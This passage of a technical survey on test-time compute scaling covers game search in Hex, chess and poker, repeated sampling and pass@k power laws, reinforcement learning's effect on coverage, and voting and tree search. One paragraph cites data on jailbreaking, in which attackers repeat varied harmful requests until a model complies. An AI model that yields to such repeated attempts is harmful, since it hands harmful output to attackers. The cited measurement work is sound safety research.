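|---|---|---|---|
| Random-number model | 1 | 400 | 67% |
| Hex | about 1.3 | about 520 | 71% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 0.55 | 220 | 59% |

The model fits only approximately even in Hex, where Neumann and Gros read α = 1.3 from Jones's own results. It fits the other two games poorly. The cause of the difference is unknown. Neumann and Gros suggest that it may be the games themselves or the network design, since they varied only network width while Jones varied both width and depth.

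The random-number model does no better with search. The old chess engine Fruit gained close to the predicted 120 Elo from each doubling of its thinking time, but Stockfish 14 gained far less. In Braun's system, the gain per doubling falls from above 120 Elo to below it. The model is useful for remembering the Hex result, but there is little evidence that it explains how players improve.

### Trading training for search

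In the experiments on the frontier, every snapshot searched 64 nodes, or positions, per move. Jones then varied this number from 1 to 512 for snapshots trained on the 9×9 board, and each snapshot's rating followed an S-curve as the number of nodes increased.

Better-trained snapshots needed less search to reach the same rating. When Jones plotted the combinations of training and test-time compute that gave equal strength, they formed straight lines on logarithmic axes. Each tenfold increase in training compute reduced the test-time compute needed by a factor of about 15. If its network stayed the same size, a player that needed 450 nodes per move could reach the same rating using 30 nodes with ten times the training compute, and 2 nodes with a hundred times. Search cannot be reduced below one node per move.

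Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, a report from the research group Epoch AI, repeated and extended the Hex experiment. They fitted the formula

Elo = E + S1(log C) + S2(log M)

where C is training compute, M is the number of search nodes, E is a constant, and S1 and S2 are separate S-curves. In their fit, the exchange rate depends on strength. Among weak players, a tenfold increase in training compute replaces about 40 times the test-time compute (1.6 orders of magnitude for 1). Among strong players, 1.6 orders of magnitude of training replace only 1.1 of search, so a tenfold increase replaces about 5 times. At perfect play the trade disappears, and only one combination of training and search is efficient. Jones's single figure of 15 lies between the two rates.

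The formula helps explain why the trade between training and search compute disappears. It adds two curves that level off, so the total reaches its maximum only when both curves do, and more of one kind of compute cannot make up for a shortage of the other. The data are consistent with this. Larger models alone stayed at least about 500 Elo below perfect play, and further progress required more search. But the result applies only to the amounts of search tested. A search of every possible continuation would play perfectly with no training, though on a 9×9 board it would be enormous.

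A fixed time per move creates another trade-off, between network size and the number of positions evaluated. Neumann and Gros gave fully trained Connect Four players equal test-time compute, so those with larger networks searched fewer nodes. Strength rose with network size, but the largest networks fell below the trend because they had too little compute left for search. With more compute per move, the trend continued to larger sizes.

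This complicates their suggestion that AlphaZero's network was too small. If the scaling law from the two simple games also held for Go and chess, a network up to 100 times larger would have made better use of the same training compute. But it would also have needed far more compute to evaluate each node, which could be a serious disadvantage in a timed game.

### Why search can replace training

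Jones at first found the trade-off between training and search surprising, because choosing one move seemed to take so little compute compared with training. His explanation is that search has to improve the choice of move in only one position, while training has to improve play in every position the program might meet.

By Braun's figures, training used an estimated 100 billion simulations, as many as the system would run in about 19,000 games of average length at 100,000 searches per move. Increasing the finished player's search from 10,000 to 100,000 searches per move added 137 Elo, while Braun expects further training with the same method to add only tens of points.

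This supports Jones's explanation for why search takes little compute, but it doesn't explain why a tenfold increase in training lets search be cut by a factor of 15 rather than 2 or 200, or why this trade-off should weaken near perfect play. Part of the answer may be that AlphaZero trains its network to choose in one evaluation the move that a search took hundreds of evaluations to find. More training then does in advance some of the work that search would do during the game.

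However, search can help networks trained in other ways. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) added a standard AlphaZero-type search, with up to 800 simulations per move, to 9×9 Go players trained with another method, KLENT. The players became stronger as the number of simulations rose.

Making up for a weaker chess network with more search can take a lot of compute. Braun trained a smaller version of the main model, with 13.4 times fewer parameters, on the main model's stored games. At 100,000 searches per move, the smaller model reached 2,873 Elo, slightly below the full model's rating at 1,000 searches. If the compute per evaluation is proportional to the number of parameters, which is only roughly true, the smaller model used about seven times as much test-time compute as the full model.

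Jones's explanation also treats all positions alike, but a player meets some far more often than others. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros counted the positions in AlphaZero's games and found that their frequencies follow Zipf's law, a pattern best known from the frequencies of words. If the positions are ranked from most to least common, the frequency of the one at rank r is roughly proportional to 1/r^α, with α between 0.8 and 1 in Connect Four and Pentago. (This α is unrelated to the one in the table above.)

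The networks predicted results best in the most common positions and worse in rarer ones, even though the common positions come early in the game and are the hardest to solve by search. The time a conventional solver needed fell exponentially with a position's frequency rank. In Connect Four, then, a trained network tends to be least accurate in the positions that search can solve fastest. This would make training and search complements as well as substitutes, which may be one reason why the best players need both.

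More training compute does not always help, either. In checkers and in Oware, an African game in which players capture seeds, strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. These games tend to end with few pieces on the board, so the same late positions come up often. The largest Oware networks learned these positions better but partly forgot what they had learned about openings, which matter more. A simple search can solve most of the late positions anyway, so the networks had used their extra capacity for something search could already do. Neumann and Gros could show the forgetting directly only in Oware, and their explanation for it is tentative.

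### Poker, and the 100,000-fold claim

The best-known comparison between training and thinking time comes from poker. Noam Brown, now a researcher at OpenAI, worked on poker programs at Carnegie Mellon University. One of them, Claudico, played 80,000 hands against four professionals in 2015 and lost by an average of 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is a forced bet). In his 2024 talk *AI Won't Plateau — if We Give It Time To Think* (transcribed by VoiceTube), Brown recalled that the program spent about 10 milliseconds on each decision, while its human opponents might think for minutes. He said that letting a program think for 20 seconds in a hand improved it as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer.

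The slides for Brown's Stanford lecture, *RL for LLMs* (2026), cite Brown and Sandholm (2017), *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, as the source of his poker scaling chart. Poker programs of this kind compute a strategy for the whole game, called a blueprint, in advance. Poker has too many situations to treat separately, so the blueprint groups similar hands into buckets and plays every hand in a bucket the same way. More buckets give a more precise strategy but require more computation and storage. During play, the program can improve on the blueprint by solving a more detailed version of the rest of the hand.

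Brown and Sandholm measured exploitability, which is how much worse a strategy does against its most damaging opponent than perfect play would. The table gives exploitability in thousandths of a big blind per hand, and lower is better. The solving method is the best they tested on the 200-bucket blueprints. All three games are simplified forms of Texas hold'em.

| Game | 200 buckets, no solving | Most buckets tested, no solving | 200 buckets with solving |
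|---|---|---|---|
| Small flop hold'em | 88.7 | 9.1 (30,000 buckets) | 9.6 |
| Large flop hold'em | 283.7 | 41.4 (30,000 buckets) | 49.1 |
| Turn hold'em | 684.6 | 345.5 (20,000 buckets) | 113.3 |

Solving during play helped a lot, but in the first two games it helped far less than a 100,000-fold increase in size. Based on interpolation between the tested blueprints, the 200-bucket strategy with solving was about as good as a strategy without solving that had 27,000 buckets in the small flop game and 21,000 in the large one, or about 140 and 110 times as many.

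Turn hold'em comes closer to Brown's figure. There, a hundredfold increase in buckets only halved exploitability, while solving cut it to a sixth. If the trend for buckets continued, matching the effect of solving would take about 180,000 times as many, or 36 million. This estimate extends a trend measured over two orders of magnitude to more than five, and 36 million is close to the 55 million situations that the buckets are meant to group. The 100,000-fold claim is therefore plausible for a game in which a larger blueprint helps very little, but it is not a general rule. The figures also compare blueprint sizes rather than the total compute used in training and play.

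These techniques were a key part of Libratus, which beat top professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em in 2017. According to slides by Brown, Libratus took 3 million core-hours to train, which cost about $100,000, and ran on 1,200 cores. Its successor Pluribus, which beat professionals at the six-player game in 2019, cost less than $150 to train and ran on 28 cores. A program that searches during play can thus be strong without expensive training, though improved algorithms also helped lower the cost.

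Extra computation during play can also make a poker program worse. Because players cannot see each other's cards, the best strategy for the rest of a hand depends on which cards the opponent is likely to hold. The simplest solving method infers the likely cards by assuming that both players have followed the blueprint so far, and a clever opponent can exploit that assumption. The method worked well in most of the tests, but with the 30,000-bucket blueprint in large flop hold'em it raised exploitability from 41 to 397, while the best of the other methods lowered it to 9.

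## Repeated sampling: many attempts at one problem

The simplest way to use more test-time compute with a language model is to have it answer the same question many times. The model picks each token at random, favouring more likely ones, so its answers vary. The measure of success is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. Repeated sampling ignores earlier attempts, whereas a game program uses what its search has already found to decide where to look next. This makes repeated sampling a natural baseline for more refined methods.

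### Coverage over thousands of attempts

The programming system AlphaCode had kept improving as attempts rose to a million per problem, but systematic measurement began with *Large Language Monkeys* by Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024). (The first author is Bradley Brown, not the poker researcher Noam Brown.) The paper used five benchmarks: GSM8K (school-level word problems), MATH (harder math problems), MiniF2F-MATH (statements to prove in the formal language Lean), CodeContests (competitive programming) and SWE-bench Lite (real issues from open-source software projects).

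On the first four benchmarks, two versions of Meta's Llama 3 made 10,000 attempts at each problem. On SWE-bench Lite, where one attempt is a long exchange with software tools, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct made 250 attempts per problem. Several smaller models also attempted problems from MATH and CodeContests.

| Model | Benchmark | Coverage with fewer attempts | Coverage with more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
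| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% (1) | 56% (250) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MATH | 82.9% (100) | 98.4% (10,000) |
| Pythia-160M | MATH | 0.27% (1) | 57% (10,000) |
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests | 0.02% (1) | 7.1% (10,000) |
| Pythia, all eight sizes | CodeContests | 0% (1) | 0% (10,000) |

With 250 attempts, a much weaker model overtook the best single-attempt system on SWE-bench Lite at the time, which solved 43% of the issues. Repetition could also save money. The DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues with five attempts per issue, for $10.80 in total. With the same software tools, single attempts by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 24.0% and 26.7%, for $39 and $51.

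With equal test-time compute, the 8-billion-parameter Llama had higher coverage than the 70-billion-parameter one on GSM8K, MATH and MiniF2F-MATH, but the larger model was almost always better on CodeContests.

The Pythia result on MATH calls for some caution because solutions are graded only on the final answer, and a model with 160 million parameters probably guessed many of the answers. Brown and colleagues read 105 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's GSM8K solutions with correct final answers and found valid reasoning in over 90%, but that check did not include Pythia's solutions.

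Many of the coverage curves are nearly straight over several orders of magnitude when the number of attempts is on a logarithmic axis. Brown and colleagues fitted them with

coverage = exp(−g × k^(−h))

where g and h are positive constants for each model and benchmark. Once coverage is high, the formula is close to 1 − g × k^(−h), so the unsolved share falls as a power law in the number of attempts. The fit was good for most curves but poor for some, most clearly on MiniF2F-MATH.

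Models from the same family had curves of similar shape, shifted sideways. This makes sense for hard problems, where pass@k depends almost entirely on the success rate multiplied by k. A model that is twice as likely to solve each hard problem on a single attempt needs half as many attempts to reach the same pass@k. In the Forethought article, Ord used these curves as the brute-force baseline for o1.

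### Why the average falls so slowly

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that the power law is puzzling. On a single problem with success rate p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially and so eventually faster than any power law.

The exponential decline appeared on individual MATH problems and again in data on jailbreaking, where an attacker repeats variations of a harmful request until a model complies. But the average over problems followed a power law in both cases, except for one of the jailbroken models.

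The table gives pass@k for three problems, with success rates of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005, to show how averaging changes the shape of the curve.

| Success rate | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | 100% |
| 0.005 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
| Mean | 18.5% | 48.3% | 79.6% | 99.8% |

The mean rises by 30, 31 and then 20 percentage points, which is almost a straight line on a logarithmic axis. Each problem has its own S-curve, centred near k = 1/p. Because each problem is ten times harder than the one before, its curve starts to climb as the previous one levels off. After 1,000 attempts no problems are left to solve, so the gains stop unless the benchmark has harder ones.

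Putting the mean success rate into the formula for a single problem overestimates the mean across problems when they vary in difficulty. With p = 18.5%, the formula predicts 87% at ten attempts, but the true mean is 48%. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, show that averaging first never underestimates the true mean. They instead model the spread of difficulty to choose model size, training data and k together.

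### The Beta distribution and the hard tail

A common way to describe that spread is the Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Its density at success rate p is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1). A small a means many very hard problems, and a small b means many very easy ones. The unsolved share U(k) after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k over this distribution:

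U(k) = ∫ (1 − p)^k × p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1) dp / B(a, b)

The integral runs from 0 to 1, and B(a, b), the beta function, is the constant that makes the density add up to one. The extra factor (1 − p)^k simply raises b by k, so

U(k) = B(a, b + k) / B(a, b)

The beta function equals Γ(a)Γ(b)/Γ(a + b), where Γ extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole. Substituting this gives

U(k) = [Γ(a + b)/Γ(b)] × [Γ(b + k)/Γ(a + b + k)]

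For large k, the second bracket approaches k^(−a), so the unsolved share falls as k^(−a) and b affects only the constant in front. If all success rates between 0 and 1 are equally common, a and b are both 1 and the unsolved share is exactly 1/(k + 1).

Intuitively, the problems still unsolved after k attempts are mostly those with success rates below about 1/k. If the density of success rates near zero is proportional to p^(a−1), the share of such problems is proportional to (1/k)^a.

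*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) derived this power law and fitted it to the curves that Brown and colleagues had measured. The fitted exponent was typically about 0.35. With that exponent, making ten times as many attempts reduces the share of unsolved problems to 45% of its previous value, and halving the share takes about seven times as many attempts.

Schaeffer and colleagues then proved more generally that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent a if and only if the density of success rates behaves like p^(a−1) near zero. The distribution does not otherwise have to be a Beta. Their result also explains the jailbreaking exception, Llama 3 8B, where the attack success rate rose faster than any power law. Attackers succeeded on every request within their budget, so there was no tail of very hard requests to slow the average.

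The exponent therefore depends on both the model and the benchmark. For the same model, repeated sampling will look more effective at large k on a benchmark that leaves out the hardest problems.

### Predicting pass@k from few samples

A developer may want to know how often a model will succeed in 10,000 attempts without running them all. The same forecast matters for safety, because a widely used model has very many chances to produce something harmful. The usual method is to measure pass@k at small k, fit a straight line on logarithmic axes, and extend it. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan et al., 2025) lists several problems with this method. The measured points all come from the same samples, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. The power law may also appear only at values of k beyond the measured range.

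As an example of this last problem, suppose the unsolved share after k attempts is 0.9/k + 0.1/k^0.2. It falls from 100% after one attempt to 15% after ten. A power law through those two points predicts that 0.4% of problems will remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, but the actual share is 2.6%. The prediction is too low because the first term dominates early on and hides the slow decline of the second.

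Schaeffer and colleagues proposed fitting the distribution of success rates instead of the curve. In tests on synthetic data, this cut the relative error in the exponent about tenfold. However, their method sorted the measured success rates into bins, and Kazdan and colleagues found that it gave too much weight to very hard problems and underestimated pass@k at large k.

The improved method fits a Beta distribution directly to the number of successes on each problem, choosing the a and b that make those counts most probable. A problem with no successes in 20 attempts then counts as evidence of a low success rate rather than a rate of exactly zero.

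It also divides the samples unevenly among problems. It always gives the next attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the one with the fewest attempts. Distinguishing a 25% success rate from a 75% one does little to help predict pass@1,000, because the model will almost certainly solve a problem with either rate within 1,000 attempts.

Kazdan and colleagues tested the method on MATH, CodeContests and a set of harmful requests, using data with 10,000 recorded attempts per problem. They predicted pass@k for k up to 1,000 from an average of 1 to 100 attempts per problem. The new method came closest to the true values across models and datasets, while the straight-line method sometimes predicted success rates above 100%.

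These tests leave forecasts for the largest k uncertain. The recorded data cannot measure success rates much below one in 10,000, and AI companies need predictions for k several orders of magnitude above 10,000. Those predictions depend almost entirely on the hardest problems, for which a small sample contains few successes or none, so a Beta distribution that fits the measured problems well can still be wrong about the hardest ones.

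### When more attempts do not help

A language model usually gives every possible text some probability, so unlimited attempts would eventually solve every problem, but the probability of a correct answer can be far too small to matter. No successes in 10,000 attempts shows, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate is below about 0.03%. The true rate could be one in 100,000 or effectively zero. Under a plain Beta distribution, no problem has a rate of exactly zero, so predicted coverage always approaches 100% as attempts increase. Levi therefore multiplies the coverage curve by a ceiling, the highest coverage the model can reach.

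Extra attempts also help less when they are correlated. Levi offers a second model in which k attempts are worth only

1 + 1/2^κ + 1/3^κ + … + 1/k^κ

independent ones, where κ measures how quickly their value declines. With κ = 0.5, 100 attempts are worth about 19 and 10,000 are worth about 199. This model fits the measured coverage curves about as well as the Beta distribution, so a curve alone cannot tell us whether the slowdown comes from hard problems or correlated attempts.

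The results for individual problems favour the first explanation, at least when a fixed model answers the same prompt each time with fresh randomness. If the model nearly always makes the same mistake on a problem, a low p already accounts for this. The formulas above do not cover attempts that build on earlier ones, as when a model repairs its own code.

Coverage is useful only if something can recognise a right answer. On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4% between 100 and 10,000 attempts. Over the same range, the best method Brown and colleagues tried for choosing an answer improved only from 40.5% to 41.4%. The next section looks at why selection does so much worse than coverage.

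Even automatic checks can limit the gains. Suppose that 1% of attempts are right and pass the tests, and another 1% are wrong but also pass. A system that returns the first passing answer will be wrong half the time, no matter how many attempts it makes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that such false positives are more common in weaker models on two programming benchmarks. Repeated sampling therefore cannot always make a weak model as accurate as a strong one. The paper also found that when wrong answers carry a penalty, the best number of attempts is often below ten.

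The benchmarks that Brown and colleagues used have flaws of this kind. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had tests that could both pass and fail the same solution, although removing those problems barely changed the results. In CodeContests, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions that the dataset lists as correct. In mathematics, *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that right answers with faulty reasoning persist as the number of samples grows, and are more common on harder benchmarks.

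### Reinforcement learning and the loss of coverage

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers makes a model's successful attempts more likely and so raises pass@1. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that it often lowers pass@k at large k. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning. In mathematics, the starting models were base models, trained only to predict text. The models did better with one attempt after reinforcement learning, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was ahead by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

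*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) gives a theoretical account of how this can happen. The model has a set of strategies that it uses across many problems, and training shifts probability towards those that succeed more often on average. Suppose strategy A can solve nine problems out of ten, only strategy B can solve the tenth, and each succeeds half the time when used on those problems. The table shows what happens if training raises the use of A from 90% to 99.9%.

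| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on the nine problems | 45% | 49.95% |
| Success rate on the tenth | 5% | 0.05% |
| Mean pass@1 | 41% | 45% |
| Mean pass@256 | nearly 100% | 91% |

Liu proves that if each strategy can solve some problems that no other strategy can, any gain in pass@1 must lower the success rate on at least one problem. If, in addition, the hardest problems depend entirely on strategies that do worse than average overall, the base model is certain to overtake the trained model at large k. Neither condition has to hold in a real model. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, training can favour it without lowering the success rate on any problem.

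Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argued that pass@k is misleading because it counts lucky guesses as successes. They counted an attempt only if another language model judged its reasoning correct as well as its answer. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning scored higher than its base model at every k up to 1,024.

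The result depends on the judge, which may reject a base model's valid but untidy reasoning. Yue and colleagues had also checked solutions by hand for guessing. On the hardest GSM8K problems that each model solved, the base model produced at least one valid solution to 24 of 25, and the trained model to 23 of 25. They saw the same reversal in programming, where guesses rarely pass all the tests. Lucky guesses may therefore explain part of the base models' advantage in mathematics, but probably not all of it.

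Later work suggests that much of the loss depends on how long training lasts and which problems it uses. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes through the MATH training set. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The version from the fifth pass was therefore better for someone who can check 256 answers per problem.

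Their explanation is that the model usually makes only about eight attempts at each problem during training. If even one succeeds, the model's success rate is probably high enough that 256 attempts would almost always solve the problem. Further training on that problem can barely raise pass@256, but it still narrows the range of answers the model gives. When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks.

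They also found that after ordinary training, the model solved some problems it hadn't solved before but failed on a larger number that it had. Some of these changes may be noise. If the model has a 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts, so the problem can switch between solved and unsolved without any change in the model.

Coverage can also grow during reinforcement learning. *Ring-Zero* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a trillion-parameter base model and tracked pass@1,024 during early training. Coverage rose at first and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising. This fits the view in the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it can already solve, but may produce new abilities near the edge of its competence.

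Problems beyond that edge are hard to learn from because many training methods compare attempts at the same problem and get no signal if all of them fail. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gave the model a little help from a teacher on selected problems of this kind, so that some attempts succeeded. This raised pass@256 more consistently than standard reinforcement learning did. Liu's proof does not rule out such gains, because it assumes a fixed set of strategies and a teacher can supply new ones.

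## Choosing among attempts: voting, scoring and tree search

Most tasks have no perfect checker, so a system that has written many answers to a question has to choose one without being able to check which are right, and it often passes over a right answer. Hariri and colleagues, who released 1.4 million attempts by open-weight models, measured this loss on 186 recent math competition problems. They had the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B grade each of 80 answers to a problem without access to the correct answer, and took the one with the highest grade.

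| Model that wrote the answers | At least one of 80 right | Chosen answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 94.6% | 86.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 72.6% | 58.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 91.9% | 75.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 93.5% | 81.7% |

Depending on the model, this method lost between 15 and 30 problems for which a right answer was available.

### Voting and its limit

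In majority voting, the system generates N complete answers, extracts the final result from each, and submits the most common one. Nearly all the compute goes into generating the answers. The winning result doesn't need an actual majority, so a right answer that appears 30% of the time can win if the wrong answers differ from one another.

As the number of attempts N grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability that the model produces it. Wu, Sun and colleagues proved in *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) that voting accuracy therefore converges to the share of problems on which the right answer is the model's most likely one. The gap to that limit shrinks exponentially with N.

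For example, suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of four types of problem, which a model gets right on 80%, 60%, 30% and 1% of attempts. Suppose also that all its wrong attempts at a given problem give the same answer.

| Attempts | Coverage | Voting accuracy | Voting on the 60% type | Voting on the 30% type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 60% | 30% |
| 5 | 72% | 45% | 68% | 16% |
| 25 | 81% | 47% | 85% | 2% |
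| 125 | 93% | 50% | 99% | 0% |
| 625 | 100% | 50% | 100% | 0% |

Voting raises accuracy on the first two types but lowers it on the last two, where the wrong answer is more common than the right one. Overall accuracy with voting levels off at 50%, while coverage keeps rising because the model occasionally solves even the hardest type.

Voting also works poorly when a question has several right answers, because they split the vote. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) tested this on questions about causal graphs, many of which have more than one valid solution. It reports that, for two models trained on the task, voting levelled off after 16 attempts, while an exact check of each answer kept improving the results up to 32.

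### Scoring finished answers

Best-of-N selection uses a reward model, which is trained to estimate how good an answer is. The system generates N answers, scores each one, and submits the highest-scoring one. This takes N generations and N scorings.

This method can find a right answer that appears only once. But it can also choose a wrong answer that the reward model scores too highly, and a larger N makes it more likely that the attempts include one. More attempts can therefore lower accuracy, as happened when Hariri and colleagues chose answers by the average probability of their tokens.

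Weighted voting is a compromise that adds up the scores of all attempts that reach the same result and submits the result with the highest total. Wu and colleagues show that, with many attempts, the winner is the result with the highest product of probability and average score. In the example above, the right answer to a problem of the 30% type wins if its average score is more than 7/3 times that of the wrong answer, while for the 1% type it would have to be more than 99 times as high. A good reward model raises the plateau, but mostly by correcting the answers to problems on which the vote was already fairly close.

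Language models without special training may be worse at picking the right answer than a simple vote. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) tested this with models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. On 150 GSM8K questions, the model acting as judge disagreed with the vote 30, 17 and 8 times. When exactly one of the two was right, the judge was right only 12% to 21% of the time. Larger models came closer to the vote's accuracy mainly because they disagreed with it less often, although the percentage for the largest model comes from at most eight questions. The paper also cites evidence that a verifier trained to judge answers can beat voting at about this model size.

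*V1* (2026) found that a model selects better when it compares answers in pairs than when it scores them one at a time. The paper also examined a method in which the model merges several answers into new ones, and found that coverage fell with every round. Merging can therefore discard a right answer that a good judge would have selected.

A verifier may also beat the vote because it can solve the problem itself, in which case its success is weak evidence of the value of extra attempts. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) separated this ability from skill at selecting answers by testing five verifiers on the same candidate answers to questions about videos. The weakest verifier gained the most from seeing the candidates, but whether a verifier beat the vote depended first on how much room for improvement the vote had left, and then on the verifier's strength.

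### Why an imperfect verifier sets a ceiling

Some verifiers, such as a program's test suite, accept or reject each attempt, so the system can keep trying until one passes. As the previous section showed, wrong attempts that pass limit accuracy however many attempts the system makes. Suppose that a share p of attempts is right, and that the verifier passes all of them along with a share f of the wrong ones. The first attempt to pass is right with probability

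p / (p + f(1 − p))

Even a very good verifier can achieve only low accuracy on hard problems. If it passes only one in 1,000 wrong attempts, the submitted answer is right 91% of the time when 1% of attempts are correct, 50% when 0.1% are, and 9% when 0.01% are. Problems with such low success rates also need the most attempts.

Stroebl and colleagues measured this effect on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. They used its original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of hidden tests to decide which programs were really correct. In one task, a program had to return only the positive numbers in a list. A faulty solution also converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

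A model's accuracy can rise no higher than the share of its passing attempts that are correct. For several of the models tested, this limit was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 4. Submitting an answer then raises the expected score only if it has more than an 80% chance of being right. The first few attempts solve most of the easy tasks, so answers that pass later come mainly from hard tasks, where false positives are more common. With this scoring, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the comparison, even with no penalty for computation.

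### Searching among unfinished answers

Best-of-n completes every attempt, including those that go wrong in the first line. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, so the system can drop weak attempts early. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained one without human labels. They had a language model complete solutions from many intermediate steps, then trained the reward model to predict how often each step led to a right answer.

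Beam search uses these scores to keep a fixed number of partial solutions. With 16 beams and a width of 4, it works as follows:

1. The language model writes 16 possible first steps.
2. The process reward model scores them, and the system keeps the best 4.
3. The language model writes 4 continuations of each, which makes 16 again.
4. The system repeats steps 2 and 3 until the solutions are complete, then chooses among them by weighted voting.

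This generates about as much text as 16 independent answers. Lookahead search makes the scores more accurate by generating k further steps before judging each step, but Snell and colleagues count it as using k + 1 times as much compute.

Monte Carlo tree search works well in board games, but in tests by Wu and colleagues it did worse than independent sampling at every compute budget. This was probably because it generated so much text to evaluate partial solutions. It also left many solutions unfinished, so there were fewer votes.

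They proposed REBASE, a tree search that uses less compute and divides the next round of continuations among partial solutions according to their scores. A partial solution with score R receives a share proportional to e^(R/T), where T controls how strongly the search favours high scores. With T = 0.2 and 16 continuations to distribute, partial solutions scoring 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 would receive 13, 3 and 0. Unlike beam search, REBASE gives the top-scoring partial solution more continuations when its lead is larger.

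### Two studies from 2024

Wu and colleagues wanted to know which model size and selection method give the best accuracy for a fixed amount of test-time compute. They tested Pythia models of several sizes, two sizes of the mathematics model Llemma, and Mistral-7B on GSM8K and on 500 problems from MATH.

Small models did best at low budgets because they could make more attempts. Their accuracy then levelled off and larger models overtook them. For Pythia on GSM8K, the fitted relation was

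log10 C = 1.19 × log10 N + 2.03

where C is the compute per question and N is the best number of parameters. Ten times the compute therefore calls for a model about seven times larger, which leaves enough for only about 1.4 times as many tokens.

The table shows results for Llemma on MATH, using weighted voting to choose the answer. Compute is in units of 10^14 FLOP per question.

| Model and method | Answers | Accuracy | Reported compute | Estimate with scoring |
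|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, independent sampling | 256 | 45.5% | 10.0 | 59 |
| 7B, REBASE | 32 | 46.8% | 1.5 | 9 |
| 34B, independent sampling | 64 | 46.7% | 12.1 | 24 |
| 34B, REBASE | 32 | 49.2% | 7.1 | 14 |

With the 7-billion-parameter model, REBASE was slightly more accurate than sampling and used about a seventh as much compute. Its advantage came from the harder problems, and the two methods were about equal on the easier ones.

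The comparison between model sizes is less certain. Wu and colleagues concluded that the 7B model needed about half as much compute as the 34B model for similar accuracy. However, at 2N FLOP per token, the reported figures for sampling correspond to about 280 tokens per answer for both models, so they appear to leave out the compute used by the 34B reward model. The last column adds an estimate of that compute. With it included, REBASE keeps its advantage, but under independent sampling the smaller model needs more compute than the larger one.

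Snell and colleagues asked how the best method depends on the difficulty of the problem. They gave Google's PaLM 2-S* model 2,048 attempts at each of 500 MATH problems and sorted the problems into five equal groups by success rate. They then compared beam search with best-of-n, both using weighted voting, with up to 256 answers per problem.

Beam search was clearly better at small budgets but often worse at large ones. On the two easiest groups of questions, its accuracy fell as the budget grew, because it found solutions that the process reward model overrated. Some of these ended in repetitive steps, and others were only one or two steps long. On the next two groups, beam search was consistently better, because the language model rarely reached a right answer without guidance. No method made much progress on the hardest group. Lookahead search, which optimised the scores most strongly,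 generally did worst for the same budget.

A second set of experiments used a model trained to revise its own answers. A single long series of revisions worked best on easy problems, while a mixture of revisions and fresh starts worked best on hard ones. The model turned about 38% of right answers back into wrong ones, so the system had to choose among all the versions instead of taking the last.

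Choosing the best method for each difficulty group reduced the compute needed by up to a factor of four. With search, 16 answers did nearly as well as 64 under best-of-n, and with revisions, 64 did better than 256. But these figures leave out the compute used to estimate difficulty, which took 2,048 attempts per problem. Snell and colleagues also estimated difficulty from the reward model's scores, which didn't require the right answers but took just as many attempts. The fourfold saving is therefore what adapting the method would achieve if each problem's difficulty were known in advance. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) later found that the best method also depends heavily on the language model and the process reward model.

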